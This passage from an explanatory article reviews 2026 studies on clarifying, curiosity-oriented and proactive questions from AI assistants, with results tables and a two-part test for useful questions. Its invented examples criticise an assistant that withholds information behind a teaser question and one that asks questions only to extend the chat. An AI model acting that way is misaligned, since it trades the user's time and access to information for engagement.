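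Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the matching question was whether the user wanted to fit the lock or have somebody else do it. The researchers prepared the answers in advance. Each participant saw three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. The faulty answers still followed the preferences the user had given. One might recommend that the user fit the lock, as they preferred, but give a delivery time of two weeks.

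Because both groups got the same number of faulty answers, the experiment can show how questions change the way people treat an answer, but not how much questions reduce an assistant's mistakes.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
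| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered the questions asked for changes for reasons of taste after 11 per cent of answers, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, presumably because the answers fitted them better. They were also happier, but they read faster and accepted more of the faulty answers.

They don't seem to have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty answers was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. The questions mostly made people more willing to accept whatever answer came next. Whether this does more harm than good depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If these acceptance rates carried over to a real product, the questions would have to prevent a quarter of the assistant's errors to keep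 the number of accepted errors the same (three quarters of 52 is 39). Good questions might well prevent that many of the errors caused by a missing detail, but they are less likely to help when the assistant ignores a deadline the user has already stated.

People were most likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision they had just discussed. They accepted 60 per cent of answers with an error there, and 43 per cent of answers with an error in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part feel settled, and that a paragraph reflecting the user's own choice looks well considered. People may also read faster when the topic is familiar. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but all of them fit the lock example. A user who has chosen to fit the lock sees instructions for fitting it, recognises that choice and moves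 on without checking the delivery date. The question was useful and the assistant used the reply correctly, but it could still have got the deadline wrong.

The researchers propose that an assistant run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it asked about. They haven't tested this, but it seems sensible because the assistant can identify those parts. Participants might also have checked more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

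### Questions that make people think

Some questions are meant to help users examine a problem rather than to fill in a missing detail. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) calls these questions curiosity-oriented and separates them from other questions in four public collections of conversations. Language models wrote the assistant's side in three of the collections, and people wrote it in the fourth.

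| Group | What the questions are about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-oriented | Gaps in knowledge, causes, alternatives, the user's own reasoning, other people's views or changed circumstances | "What assumptions are you making?" |
| Other | Context, unclear wording, details of the task or keeping the conversation going | "Would you like me to continue?" |
| Problematic | Private information, or pushing the user towards an answer | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

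A language model did the sorting. It rejected about a quarter of the 309,909 candidate questions because they weren't addressed to the user at all. Many were quiz items or lines of fictional dialogue, which a count of question marks would have included. Curiosity-oriented questions made up between 21 and 39 per cent of the rest, depending on the collection. (The abstract's range of 17 to 28 per cent seems to include the rejected candidates in the total.)

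The researchers then paired each curiosity-oriented question with another question on a similar topic from the same family of models, and compared the users' next messages. In the chats with language models, users' replies to curiosity-oriented questions were about 3 to 11 words longer and had more words such as "why" and "how". The increase in such words was largest after questions about the user's own reasoning and smallest after questions about causes.

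These richer replies are proxies, like the number of words typed in the MIT experiments, and nobody asked these users whether a question had helped them. Some of the difference must come from the form of the question, since "yes" is a complete answer to "Would you like me to continue?" but not to "What assumptions are you making?" Thoughtful users may also prompt thoughtful questions. Even after the matching, users had written longer messages before the curiosity-oriented questions than before the others.

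Any effect also seems to fade quickly. Borah and colleagues found no reliable difference in curiosity between the two groups over the next five user messages. They see a gain of 1.4 percentage points at the fifth message as an encouraging sign of a delayed effect, but it is within the margin of error and could easily be noise.

In a separate test, 50 people made 230 comparisons between a direct answer, a curiosity-oriented question and another kind of question. They most often preferred the direct answer, but more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would keep them thinking. They were more open to being asked a question when they wanted help with a dilemma, creative work or research than when they wanted an explanation. But they had to choose between an answer and a question, and an assistant can answer first and then ask a question.

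Telling a model to use its judgement may not be enough to make it selective about asking questions. In a small trial, GPT-5-mini was told to ask questions when needed, and it asked a question in 96 per cent of 80 replies. The researchers had picked messages that were good opportunities for a question, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, but it is still very high.

### Suggestions that didn't prolong conversations

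An assistant can also volunteer help without requiring a reply. Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, followed computer science students who spent four months building a web application with help from GPT-4. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had a "proactive" version that offered tips, questions to ask next and improved versions of the students' requests. A third had a chatbot that was given extra background about the project.

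| | Ordinary | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Productivity (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| User messages per conversation | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Students rated the proactive version as more helpful, but it didn't significantly increase the number of messages per conversation. This is the opposite of the usual problem with engagement heuristics. About two thirds of the proactive group used the suggested questions or improved requests, but they used them less over time, perhaps because they had learned to manage without them.

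The evidence is fairly weak. Of the 93 students who began the study, 47 answered the first monthly survey and only 13 answered the last. The students also felt no more productive with the proactive version, so the higher helpfulness ratings may partly reflect a more pleasant experience. Wittig and colleagues combined suggestions with tips and rewritten requests, so it's unclear which of these the students valued.

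### A practical test for questions

Taken together, these studies suggest two things to ask about any question an assistant wants to put to a user:

- Would the user's answer change what the assistant does next?
- Could the assistant have given the information already?

A question is normally useful if the answer changes what the assistant does next and the assistant could not have proceeded properly without asking. The clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment meet this standard, because each reply led to a different recommendation and only the user knew the preference. The first condition alone is too easy to satisfy. For example, the answer to "Would you like me to continue?" changes what happens next, but the assistant could often have continued without asking.

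Here are four invented examples:

| User's message | Assistant's question | Would the answer change what it does? | Could it have given the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" | "Which tablets do you take?" | Yes | No |
| "What's the capital of Australia?" | "Canberra. Have you ever been there?" | No | There is nothing to give |
| "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?" | "Want to know what sets the stain for good?" | Yes | Yes |
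| "Should I retrain as a nurse?" | "What would you miss about your present job?" | Probably | Partly |

The question about tablets is useful because some combinations are dangerous and the assistant can't know what the user takes. The user should still check the advice that follows, since even good questions made Zheng and colleagues' participants less careful. The question about Canberra only extends the conversation. That might be welcome in a companion app, where the purpose is to talk, but this user wanted a fact. The wine question is a teaser, and a "yes" changes the next message only because the assistant withheld information.

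The user's answer to the nursing question could change the advice. Thinking about the question might also help the user even if the assistant never saw the answer, but the test doesn't measure that benefit. However, if the assistant sends only the question, the user doesn't get facts it could have given immediately, such as how long the training usually takes. A better response would give those facts first and then ask the question.

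Developers could check much of this automatically. To test a question, they could give the assistant two very different answers and see whether its next message changes in any way that matters. To test an offer, they could ask for the offered information directly in a new conversation. If the assistant can provide it there without learning more about the user, it could have included it in the original reply.
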